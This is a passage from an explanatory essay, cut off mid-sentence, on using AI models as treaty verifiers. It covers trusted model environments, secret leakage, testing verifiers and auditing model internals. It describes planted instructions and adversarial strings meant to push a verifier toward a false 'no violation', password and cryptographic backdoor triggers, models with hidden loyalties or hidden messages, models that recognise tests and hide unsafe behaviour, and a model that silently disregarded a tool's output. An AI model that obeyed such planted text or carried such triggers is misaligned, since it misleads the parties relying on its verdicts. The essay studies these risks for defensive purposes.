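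Explaining how a model does one task does not rule out a hidden trick elsewhere in the network. The main components in the quotation-mark task have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. An inspector would want to know what the other 32 do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to this because it examines weights one at a time without starting from a chosen task. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, which is not possible in ordinary models, but a trick could still be hidden in the unexplained weights.

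Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An engineer looking at one weight per second would need about four months to get through ten million, and understanding them would take much longer. The sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". For now, the language models that engineers can partly read are ones that complete simple Python code.

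### Stating a treaty question so that a tool can prove it

A proof tool needs the question in mathematical form. For a warhead spectrum, engineers can supply this. Let M be the count in one bin of a genuine warhead's spectrum. Chance will rarely move it by more than three times its square root, so the two sides could ask for a proof of the following statement:

If every bin's count stays within 3√M of its original value, the verdict remains "pass".

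For a bin with 22,000 counts, this allows a change of about 445, or 2 per cent. A network with twelve inputs falls between the aircraft networks and the sentence filter in the table, so if it were as small as they are, a proof tool could probably settle the question quickly.

But the genuine spectrum is secret. If the host ran the proof tool in private, the inspector would have to trust the host's report of the result. The two sides could instead agree on a public range wide enough to contain the real spectrum and try to prove the statement for the whole range. If the range is too wide, it will include spectra that ought to fail, and the statement will be false.

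The statement also mainly protects the host, because it rules out false alarms. The inspector wants to know that no fake can pass. Engineers can express part of this, for instance by requiring that any spectrum with too few counts at the plutonium-239 energies fail. But they have no formula for "every object that is not a warhead", which would have to cover anything the host might build. A proof also takes the network's input numbers as given. If the host has doctored the digitiser, the proof is still valid, but those numbers may have little to do with the object in the container.

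With documents, even the set of inputs is hard to describe. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 texts of 100 words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof about all inputs is practical only if something like a grammar or a logical formula defines the set. The proof for the sentence filter in the competition avoids this problem by covering only the steps after a separate language model has turned each sentence into numbers.

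*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses lists of synonyms to stand in for "sentences with the same meaning". Replacing a single word with a listed synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time. Some of those changes may have been correct, because a synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence. For example, "culture" can refer to bacteria in a dish or to the habits of an office, and a program that reads laboratory records must not confuse the two.

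If a treaty capped the computation used to train AI models, a program could add up the operations in a training log and compare the total with the cap. Engineers could prove that the program does this correctly, but they could not prove from the log alone that it lists every training run.

"This laboratory has no weapons purpose" is even harder to express as a formula. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a tank of bacteria is legal can depend on what its owners intend to do with it, and intention can't be calculated from purchase records and floor plans. Governments could agree on a substitute, such as a rule that flags any laboratory that buys more than 500 litres of fermenter capacity without declaring it. Engineers could prove that a program follows the rule, and diplomats could read the rule in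 a few seconds. But a host could also read it and avoid being flagged by buying 490 litres.

A readable model does not need a formal statement of what counts as a weapons purpose. The two sides could look at a list of warning signs and argue about each one. But to learn such a list from data, a computer needs many examples with known answers, and only a handful of state biological weapons programmes are well documented. Human inspectors also notice things that are on no list, such as a vaccine plant with no customers or a locked room missing from the floor plan. A general model might detect them too, if it had the right documents and photographs.

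## General models as verifiers and what their capability buys

A vaccine plant with no customers looks suspicious only to someone who has seen its sales records and knows how such plants normally earn money. Nobody can build a narrow verifier for this kind of judgement, because nobody knows in advance which documents will matter.

Treaties on AI would need similar judgements. Suppose a company declares that some code trains a weather model. A narrow program can hash the files and search them for forbidden functions, but the company chose the functions' names and could have given a forbidden function a harmless one. A verifier has to trace the code through hundreds of files to find out whether a module called "rainfall loader" loads rainfall data.

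Training logs are just as easy to disguise, since a company could record a banned run as forty small tests. A verifier might detect this if the last test starts from a partly trained model that no earlier logged test produced, or if an engineer's message mentions a run missing from the log. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the contradiction might be between documents in different languages, such as an annual report in French that lists a laboratory as closed in 2019 and a procurement notice in Russian for fermenters it ordered in 2023.

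### Letting a model read the secrets

A human inspector could make all these judgements, but would remember the host's secrets after leaving. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that operators can erase a computer's memory but not a person's. They consider making human assessors live and work in isolated buildings for years afterwards, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

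They prefer automated checks run in a neutral country, in a data centre that both governments inspect and monitor. The host supplies its data encrypted, and the data centre runs an agreed check on the data, gives both sides the result, and deletes the rest. The check can be as complicated as an AI system that reads text or watches video.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind describe what this would require of a general model. They call their design a trusted capable model environment. Their simplest example is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model and on a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They also agree that A and B must be whole numbers of a fixed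 size, so that neither millionaire can slip in extra instructions. Only the words "first" and "second" can leave the system, which stops the model from repeating a number.

The design has three requirements. Statelessness means the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so it cannot carry a secret out of an inspection or treat a party differently because of an earlier inspection. Controlled information flow means data enter and leave only by routes fixed in advance, and the parties can confirm which model, prompt and limits are in use. Trustworthiness means the model can do the task and does it as the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues say all three are only partly achievable now.

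One of their examples is close to a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system. The model can read the code but cannot change anything, and it can output only YES or NO. If it finds a violation, it outputs YES and both sides receive a notice. The same system could check compliance with an AI treaty if it inspected an AI developer for a banned training run.

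### How it differs from cryptography

Cryptographers can already compute a joint result from private data. In multi-party computation, the parties write the task as a circuit of simple logical steps and evaluate it in encrypted form. Shumailov and colleagues describe two companies that want to count the customer age groups they both target. With five age groups, the circuit needs five comparisons and a sum, and running it probably takes fewer computing resources than running a language model. But larger circuits need more resources, and nobody can write a circuit that checks whether code does what its owner declared.

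The general model can attempt that question, but its answer has a weaker guarantee. Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematical problems that experts believe to be hard, while the model environment relies on what Shumailov and colleagues call heuristic assumptions about the model and the machine it runs on. They accept that better engineering can only partly fix this, because a question in ordinary language does not correspond to one exact function.

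One hypothetical design meant to meet all the requirements is an open model, one whose weights are public, built directly into hardware. The parties X-ray the hardware and compare the image with the blueprints. The memory loses its contents when the power goes off, a metal enclosure blocks radio signals, and the output can only be a number from 1 to 10.

This is an information barrier that uses a language model instead of the chi-squared sum. Like the X-rays that Kütt and Glaser planned for the 6502, the image could confirm that the hardware matches its design. Engineers know what each part of the 6502 is for, but the image would not make the effect of the model's weights any clearer.

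### The graph-colouring test

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a small, exact task. The model had to say whether a proposed three-colouring of a graph was valid, meaning that each point has one of three colours and no two connected points share a colour. Across a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Its YES answers were correct 83 per cent of the time (its precision), but it answered YES to only 14 per cent of the valid colourings (its recall).

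These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered YES would have scored about twice as well as the model. If a valid colouring represented compliance, the model would have classed six out of seven compliant hosts as violators.

The prompt may partly explain the errors. Its instructions numbered the colours 1 to 3, but its example gave some points the colour 0. If the test colourings also used 0, a model that followed the instructions literally would have rejected valid ones. Two governments negotiating a prompt would have to check it for mistakes like this.

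Newer models are much better at graph colouring, although the later tests ask them to find a colouring, which is harder than checking one. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, used graphs of four to eight points. On difficult problems, ordinary language models made errors more than 60 per cent of the time, however the question was worded. Two early reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had error rates that started at just over 10 and 15 per cent. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces such models' mistakes to problem features they had made up. A verifier with this fault could accuse a host over something that was never in its files.

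In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder problems, chosen because at least one leading model had failed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since replaced by newer models, correctly judged whether a colouring existed in 91 per cent of the colouring problems and gave a fully correct answer, including the colouring itself where there was one, in 41 per cent. Across all types of problem, access to a programming tool raised GPT-5.5's score from 67 to 81 per cent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 recognised colouring problems disguised as logical formulas in more than a dozen of 70 cases.

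The 35 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to current models. It also matters less than it seems to, because a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues found that their model wrote such code more reliably than it checked colourings itself. A treaty would need a general model for questions that no such code can answer. Those questions rarely have known answers to compare the model's against, so its error rate is harder to measure.

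### A working version

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system of this kind. It runs a language model in a trusted execution environment on a server that none of the parties trusts. The parties must still all trust the chip's manufacturer, which rival states may refuse to do. In one application, a party supplies a private document and others ask questions about it. Another finds the categories that several private collections share, and a third answers questions from a private database.

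Because the system answers in free text, it can leak secrets in many more ways than if it answered only YES or NO. Duddu and He therefore added two defences. First, they retrained the model to withhold secrets even while an algorithm disturbed its internal activity in the way most likely to make it reveal them. Second, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, reads every answer before release and rewrites any in which it finds a secret.

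The table gives the results of testing three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on questions about a private document. Answer quality is the overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Hostile questions use known techniques for getting around a model's restrictions, and indirect questions ask the model to describe a secret or spell it out.

| Model | Answer quality, before and after the defences | Answers to hostile questions that revealed a secret | Answers to indirect questions that revealed a secret |
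|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64, then 0.62 | 100%, then 3% | 64%, then 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81, then 0.80 | 100%, then 1% | 49%, then 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.73, then 0.71 | 59%, then 2% | 66%, then 3% |

The defences lowered performance more in other cases. When Gemma had to find shared categories, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Retraining alone could also increase leaks. In the database application, it raised the share of indirect questions that made Gemma reveal a secret from 67 to 89 per cent. Adding the second model then reduced this to 5 per cent.

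The main model takes two or three seconds to answer a question about a document. The second model's check adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite adds another 29.4. Signing a statement of which model ran, on which inputs, adds less than 0.2 per cent. Duddu and He cite about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for running a model of similar size under multi-party computation, so a reply of 100 words would take more than eight hours. Their own system reads every record for each batch of questions to hide which ones are relevant, and they consider this impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

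The true leakage is probably higher than the table shows. Duddu and He counted only the names, places, dates, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers that a standard program had found in the documents, and they describe their figures as a lower bound. That count would not include a warhead's isotopic mix or a company's training method. They also used Qwen3-8B to judge whether an answer revealed a secret indirectly, so Qwen3-8B could miss a disguised secret as the monitor and miss it again as the judge.

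Timing could also leak information. The main model always produces the same number of tokens, so the time it takes doesn't depend on the length of the answer. But an answer takes about 40 seconds if it needs a rewrite and about 11 if it doesn't. Anyone timing the answers could tell which ones had contained a secret, unless the operators delayed the faster answers to match.

### The case for a general verifier

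Governments already accept human inspectors, even though a host cannot examine an inspector's mind for hidden instructions. The host relies instead on escorts, restricted routes and limits on what the inspector may carry. A general model could work under much tighter restrictions. Both sides could hold identical copies and test them in private on thousands of invented cases. They could then freeze the weights and, after each inspection, delete everything the model had read.

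In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that the United States and China could check compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. He describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the commercial technology behind such demonstrations is good enough for commercial models, but he is not confident it would withstand a determined effort by the US or Chinese government to defeat it.

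He also argues that all parties can inspect code down to the last byte, which they cannot do with a person. This is true of the program that enforces the output limits, but it isn't true in any useful sense of a general model's weights.

Demand for general models as verifiers may grow if states stop admitting inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, Russia opposes intrusive inspections, and the political climate makes a successor as strong as New START unlikely. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so even a fallible general model could help with verification, provided that its findings were used only to start an inquiry.

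Harack and colleagues would keep people available for that stage. If an automated check found a problem, a human assessor could look at the parts of the data the host agreed to show, then report a single bit, in or out of compliance. They suggest the assessor might even signal the result with a flag visible from far outside the building.

A general model's breadth is less useful if the host knows exactly what the model will look for, and the host has to approve the prompt in Shumailov and colleagues' design. Harack warns that a party that knows the tests can prepare to pass them, so he wants the inspector to be able to keep their content secret. But then the host cannot be sure that the questions are about compliance. The two sides could agree on a broad prompt, such as "does anything in these files suggest an undeclared training run?" This would give the host little help in preparing but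 would leave much more to the model's interpretation.

### Who has vetted the model?

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model, found no known backdoors and confirmed that it can do the task. For rival states, that vetting is most of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on current evaluations to show that a model follows agreed behaviour, because they cannot assess what it tends to do in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a contrast with nuclear treaties, whose instruments take physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. Research into the internals of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

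The limits on output solve part of this problem for the host. Even a model with a hidden trick can leak very little of the host's documents if it has no memory, no network connection and only two permitted words. Certification therefore depends mainly on the machine around the model, which engineers can examine. The limits don't protect the inspector, because a cheating host needs only one false NO. The model can produce it even when the machine works perfectly, so authentication still depends on the weights.

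The inspector could supply the model and the host could supply the machine that restricts it, much as Sandia's engineers proposed for information barriers. The host would not need to understand the model to be confident that only one word could leave the machine. The model could still be built to make false accusations, so the treaty should not treat a YES as proof. The inspector would have to confirm that the host's machine ran the model, which is a hardware attestation problem.

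### Documents written to mislead the model

The host writes many of the documents that the model reads. It could add a comment to its code stating that inspectors had already cleared the next module, and the model might treat this as true. It could also use the model's weights to calculate a string of meaningless characters that pushes the answer towards NO. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make such attacks easier, but they also say that a trusted execution environment can fully prove which model ran only if the model and its software are open. An inspector who wants that proof therefore has to give the host the information it needs to plan an attack.

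Duddu and He's results offer little reassurance here, because the attacks they report try to extract secrets, whereas a treaty host already has the secrets and wants the verifier to give a false answer.

Stricter input limits would help. For example, a program could delete all comments and rename every function before passing the code to the model. But the message that mentions a missing training run is also free text, and removing such material would remove much of the reason for using a general model.

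Another defence is for the host to publish hashes of its files before the two sides pick a model at random from several candidates. To be sure of deceiving the chosen model, the host would need text that fooled all of them. That is harder than fooling one, though attacks often carry over between models. A planted instruction would also remain in the files as evidence of cheating if another model or a human assessor noticed it.

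### Guesses and shared blind spots

A verifier that can output only YES or NO must choose one even when the documents do not settle the question. Some of Pati and colleagues' problems had no solution, and the models had to recognise this. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right on 95 per cent of the impossible problems but only 15 per cent of the solvable ones, which could result from frequently guessing "no solution". A verifier that answered "no violation" whenever it was unsure would almost always be right about honest hosts but would miss many violators.

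The parties could allow a third answer, "cannot tell". This would leak little more, since a choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits. But a dishonest host could then keep its records vague enough to get that answer every time, so the treaty would have to attach a consequence to it, such as a visit from a human assessor.

A model may also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept a wrong answer from itself or another model in its family. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues think models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. In an AI treaty,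 the host's models may have written much of the code under inspection, so a verifier from the same family would be a bad choice. A maker could also deliberately train a model to favour its own country, and a test on mathematics problems would not reveal this.

Each state could instead supply a model, and an alarm from either would start an inquiry. If each model missed 20 per cent of violations and their errors were independent, both would miss only 4 per cent. False alarms would increase, however. If each model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest hosts, nearly 10 per cent would be flagged by at least one. Models trained on much of the same public text probably share some errors, so they would together miss more than 4 per cent of violations.

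### What repeated answers reveal

A YES or NO answer reveals at most one bit, but an inspector who can ask follow-up questions can collect many. Suppose the inspector asks whether a training run used more than a certain number of operations, then uses the answer to choose the next number. Each question halves the remaining range, so twenty questions can pick out one value in a million. The treaty can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and limiting how often the inspector may ask them.

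Combining questions also reduces the leak. Asking "Has the host broken any of these fifty rules?" releases one bit, whereas asking about each rule separately releases up to fifty. But if the answer is YES, the inspectors don't know which rule to investigate.

A model with a hidden trick could also use its answers to send a message. In the regulator example, the parties hear only about violations, so an honest host expects to hear nothing, and any message must be a false alarm. The host would notice it, but a single false alarm can carry much more than one bit. If the model checks 1,024 files separately and flags one, its choice of file conveys ten bits, enough to identify one silo in Simmons's field of 1,000 missiles. The model needs no memory for this if each check includes both the secret and the file's number. Releasing one answer for the whole batch would reduce the ten bits to one.

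## Testing a verifier on known cases

Two governments can test a model without understanding its weights by giving it files whose correct answers they know and counting its mistakes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, already tests laboratories this way. It relies on laboratories in its member states to analyse samples from inspections. Some of those states are rivals, so the OPCW tests the laboratories on samples secretly spiked with known chemicals.

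In the test round described by OPCW (2025), Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down added eight chemicals to samples, and a Brazilian army laboratory graded the results. Of the 23 other laboratories that reported on time, seven identified all eight chemicals, including one in China and two in Russia. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F. Under the rules in OPCW (2024), a laboratory must normally take a test every year and needs three As, or two As and a B, on its last three tests. If it fails, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The scheme is still running, and OPCW (2026) covers a round that ended in March 2026.

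Sixteen of the 23 laboratories missed the same chemical, so a majority vote among them would have missed it too. The same could happen with AI models trained on similar text.

The OPCW also grades the evidence behind each answer. A Danish laboratory named four of the eight chemicals but got no credit for them, because its data were insufficient. A verifier that outputs only YES or NO gives an examiner no evidence to grade.

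### A sealed test between two states

For an AI verifier, the two sides would first publish a hash of the model's weights, prompt and settings, so that nobody could adjust the model to suit the test. Each side would then write its cases and answers and publish a hash of them, adding random filler like that on the punched-card template. After the model had judged every case, both sides would reveal their answers, check them against the hashes and count the errors together.

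Fixing one model in advance matters because a supplier that enters several and keeps the best will get a misleading score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI laboratory that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Suppose each of 27 models gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, and their errors are independent. Each has a 4 per cent chance of judging 30 cases without a mistake, but there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

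The host will submit test files that are innocent but look suspicious, to guard against false alarms. The inspector will submit files that disguise violations, to guard against missed ones, and it can stage some of these violations itself. For example, to test a verifier for a cap on AI training, a company in the inspecting state could carry out a long training run, log it as forty small tests and hand over the files. Nobody can lawfully stage a biological weapons programme, so for a biological weapons treaty the two sides would depend on invented records and the few well-documented past programmes.

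The inspector will base its staged violations on tricks its own engineers know, which may differ from the host's. The host knows the best ways to cheat in its own laboratories but has no reason to reveal them. If the treaty binds both states, each is both inspector and host, so each will probably leave its best ways of hiding violations out of the test.

The two sides may also disagree about the correct answers to the test cases. An inspector could submit files labeled as a violation when nothing in them shows one. The OPCW discusses preliminary results with the laboratories and gives them two weeks to comment. A test of an AI verifier would need a similar stage.

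### Keeping the cases secret

Some of the best test cases will contain real secrets. If both sides hold the weights, each can run these cases on its own machines, but the other side then has to trust the reported score. They could instead use a trusted execution environment. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure in which the chip signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test program and the test cases to one published score. In Duddu and He's system, the chip also signs a hash of each private input. A side that later had to prove what it submitted for one case could reveal that case and keep the rest secret.

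Trask and colleagues ran what they believe is the first such test to hide a company's leading-class model from the outside tester and the tester's prompts from the company. Google loaded its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a protected area on its own cloud service. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, loaded prompts that no model had processed before, and its staff graded the answers.

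Rival states could not accept this arrangement as it stood. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the statement identifying the software that had run, and some of Google's code was closed to inspection. Everyone also had to trust the chipmakers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. The score would then be harder to fake, but the risk of leaking secrets would increase because an attacker would need to compromise only one of the chips.

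Once both sides have opened a case, it is little use for testing the next model, because that model's makers could train on it. A program in the protected area could count the errors without showing anyone the cases. The two sides would then need to open only a random sample to check that the answers were honest.

### What a perfect score proves

If a model errs on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it judges n randomly chosen cases correctly is

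(1 − p)^n.

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting all 300 test cases right, and a worse model has a smaller chance. After a perfect score on 300 cases, the two sides can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's error rate is below 1 per cent. For n tests without an error, the limit is about 3/n, so 30,000 such tests support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000". A single error in 300 tests raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

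Drug researchers use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n. The absence of cases does not show that the drug never causes it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study, planned for 1,250 patients, of a painkiller already approved for use. If none had liver trouble, the upper limit on that risk would be 2.4 in 1,000.

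The limit applies separately to false alarms and missed violations. If 270 of 300 test cases are innocent and 30 are violations, a perfect score puts the false alarm rate below about 1.1 per cent, but the rate of missed violations only below about 10 per cent. Violations are harder to obtain than innocent cases, and few states could stage 30,000 of them. Software could produce variations on a few hundred, but variations on the same disguise are not independent tests.

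By this standard, identifying all eight chemicals in the test proves little by itself, because a laboratory that misses 31 per cent of chemicals would still identify all eight about one time in twenty. The OPCW partly compensates for this by repeating the tests and requiring supporting data.

### A trigger that random tests miss

Suppose whoever trained the model taught it to answer "no violation" whenever a file contains one particular 40-bit pattern, about the length of five typed characters. A host that knows the pattern could get that answer by typing it once in a file. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such patterns. If each test file contains one random pattern, a million tests have about a one in a million chance of including the right one. A 95 per cent chance would take 3.3 trillion tests, or more than a century at a thousand tests a second.

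The 3/n rule is still correct in this case, because the model errs on fewer than one random file in a trillion, but the host does not choose its files at random.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes how often a trigger appears in testing from how often it appears in use. If a trigger is present in one test input in 1,000, testers need 2,996 random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it, which is the 3/n rule in reverse. In the worst case, choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help, because the doctored model gives exactly the same answers as an honest one until a test hits the trigger, so earlier answers give no clue where to look.

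Srivastava also constructs a trigger that no feasible amount of black-box testing could find. Each input contains two numbers, and the model misbehaves only if a certain function turns the second number into the first. The function is easy to compute, but reversing it requires a secret key. The key's owner can compute a matching second number for any first number, whereas a tester has to guess. The proof assumes that testers cannot compute the function themselves. If they could extract it from the weights, they could make matching pairs, but extracting it would be an audit of the model's internals.

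A government could have such a trigger built into its own country's model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could secretly train its model to ignore agreed rules when it receives a password. Rewording or translating every file before the model reads it would probably destroy a five-character pattern, but it would not remove a trigger made of ordinary facts, such as a vaccine plant in a river port with a Portuguese supplier, because an accurate rewording or translation has to keep those facts.

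### Models that recognise a test

The statistics are also valid only if the model treats a test like a real inspection. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. In all three commercial families the newest model did best, with Anthropic's scores rising from 76 to 89 per cent and Google's from 76 to 87.

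Open models also tend to recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished tests from real use. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the closed model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified exactly what a test of its behaviour was for.

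A model may recognise a test and still behave normally. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the paper treats the scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check.

Some evidence suggests, though, that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and changed how models behaved on safety-related tasks. The direction of the effect varies. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some work in which models hid unsafe behaviour during evaluations and other work in which they deceived more on test-like prompts than in natural conversation. A test could therefore make a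 verifier look either better or worse than it is.

The OPCW's tests are easy to recognise too. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, explains that a test set comes with its blank sample labelled, whereas a real set consists of three containers with nothing to show which is which. The laboratory tried out a more realistic test format. The parties to an AI treaty could also make real inspections look like tests, by using the same prompt and file format for both and mixing secret test cases in with real files. This would make it harder for the model to tell the two apart by their format, but a host could still plant a pattern in its own files.

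### Changed conditions and leaked tests

A verifier that works well in one place may not work in another, just as the Nevada formula for bomb yields did not work in Alaska. AI models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Meta's Llama 3.1 model to fit it into a protected area. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, which also ran with a different limit on text length. On two ordinary machines the compressed model scored 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, a difference the researchers attributed to randomness in word selection. Two governments would therefore have to test the exact version they planned to use and agree on how to control the randomness.

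Test questions may not carry over between models either. Li and colleagues found that the questions that best revealed one model's awareness of tests sometimes worked no better than chance on another. If the parties replace their verifier with a newer model, they need to test the new model and check that the old test still works on it.

Leaked tests produce scores that are too high. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions, and a 2026 study in which leaks inflated larger models' scores more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends keeping tests secret because a developer who knew them could also train a model to behave safely, or to hide its abilities, on those tasks alone.

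### Trust by track record

People rely on many things whose inner workings they cannot examine. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, sometimes before anyone fully understands how the drugs work. Governments accept human inspectors because of their training and track record. Seismologists can check their methods against explosions of known size, as Soviet and American teams did in 1988.

Supporters of black-box tests also argue that they work on any kind of model, are easy for auditors to repeat, and show what the system actually does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such tests as the minimum for an informative audit. In 2021 Google went further, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

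Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call Google's claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers must guess which ones matter, and their guesses have proved unreliable at finding hidden triggers. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who have the model's weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure. Srivastava's proofs strengthen this argument by showing that, in the worst case, better-chosen tests would not solve the problem.

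The two positions are compatible if the first is about accidental errors and the second about planted ones. Drug trials work because a drug's side effects don't depend on whether it is being tested. A track record is much weaker evidence about someone who may be working for the other side, because a spy can do honest work for ten years before the one job that matters.

Accidental errors can also become as dangerous as planted ones if the host has a copy of the verifier. Suppose the model wrongly clears one disguised violation in 10,000, which is the upper limit that 30,000 tests without an error would support. The host needs only one disguise that works, and if it tries a million on its own copy, it can expect to find about a hundred.

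The value of a perfect score therefore depends on who trained the model and who can copy it. A model that a third party released before anyone proposed the treaty is unlikely to contain a trigger meant for it, just as the 6502 processor is unlikely to contain a flaw meant for warhead inspections. But the host could still search an openly released model for accidental errors. If the two rivals built the verifier together, one could still plant an error. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) expects the difficulty of hiding a backdoor in shared verification technology to vary greatly between methods. If one rival trained the verifier alone, the other would need evidence from inside the model, because a million perfect tests would not rule out a backdoor triggered by a five-character password.

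## Auditing the inside of a large model for a suspicious rival

Suppose Washington proposes a model trained by an American company as a verifier, and Beijing has to decide whether to accept it. Even if the model has done well on black-box tests, Beijing needs to know that it has no hidden loyalty, such as a tendency to resolve doubtful cases in favor of American laboratories, and no secret trigger that changes a verdict. Beijing also needs to know that the model's answers contain no concealed channel like the one Simmons found in digital signatures. Strict limits on output remove most of such a channel's capacity, but they do not prevent a hidden loyalty or trigger from affecting the verdict.

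Researchers have built models with each of the three faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. A third hides messages in its output as character codes, but only when it appears to be producing training data.

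### Four kinds of tool

When a model processes a file, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one file to the next.

A probe is a formula for detecting one concept in a model's activations. Suppose each activation had only three numbers. Activations for files about American laboratories average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and those for Chinese ones average (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), so the difference is (0.8, 0, 0.1). To score a new file, the auditor multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the difference and adds the results. The American average scores 0.77 and the Chinese average 0.12. The auditor then removes every name and address from an American file. Its activation is now (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), which scores 0.69, so the model has probably still identified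 the laboratory's country. A model has to recognise a country before it can favour it, but recognition alone doesn't prove favouritism. Building a probe requires examples of the concept, so auditors can't build one for a trigger they haven't thought of.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples. It learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the passages that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used features to study why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored results from other software. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a program that they had rigged to return 492. The model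 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An "ends in 91" feature had become active while the model was reading the question, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature when the model read the program's output. The model was right here, but a treaty verifier that behaved the same way might settle on an answer early and disregard a document that contradicted it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built a tool that translates activations into ordinary text, using two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals, and the measure of success is

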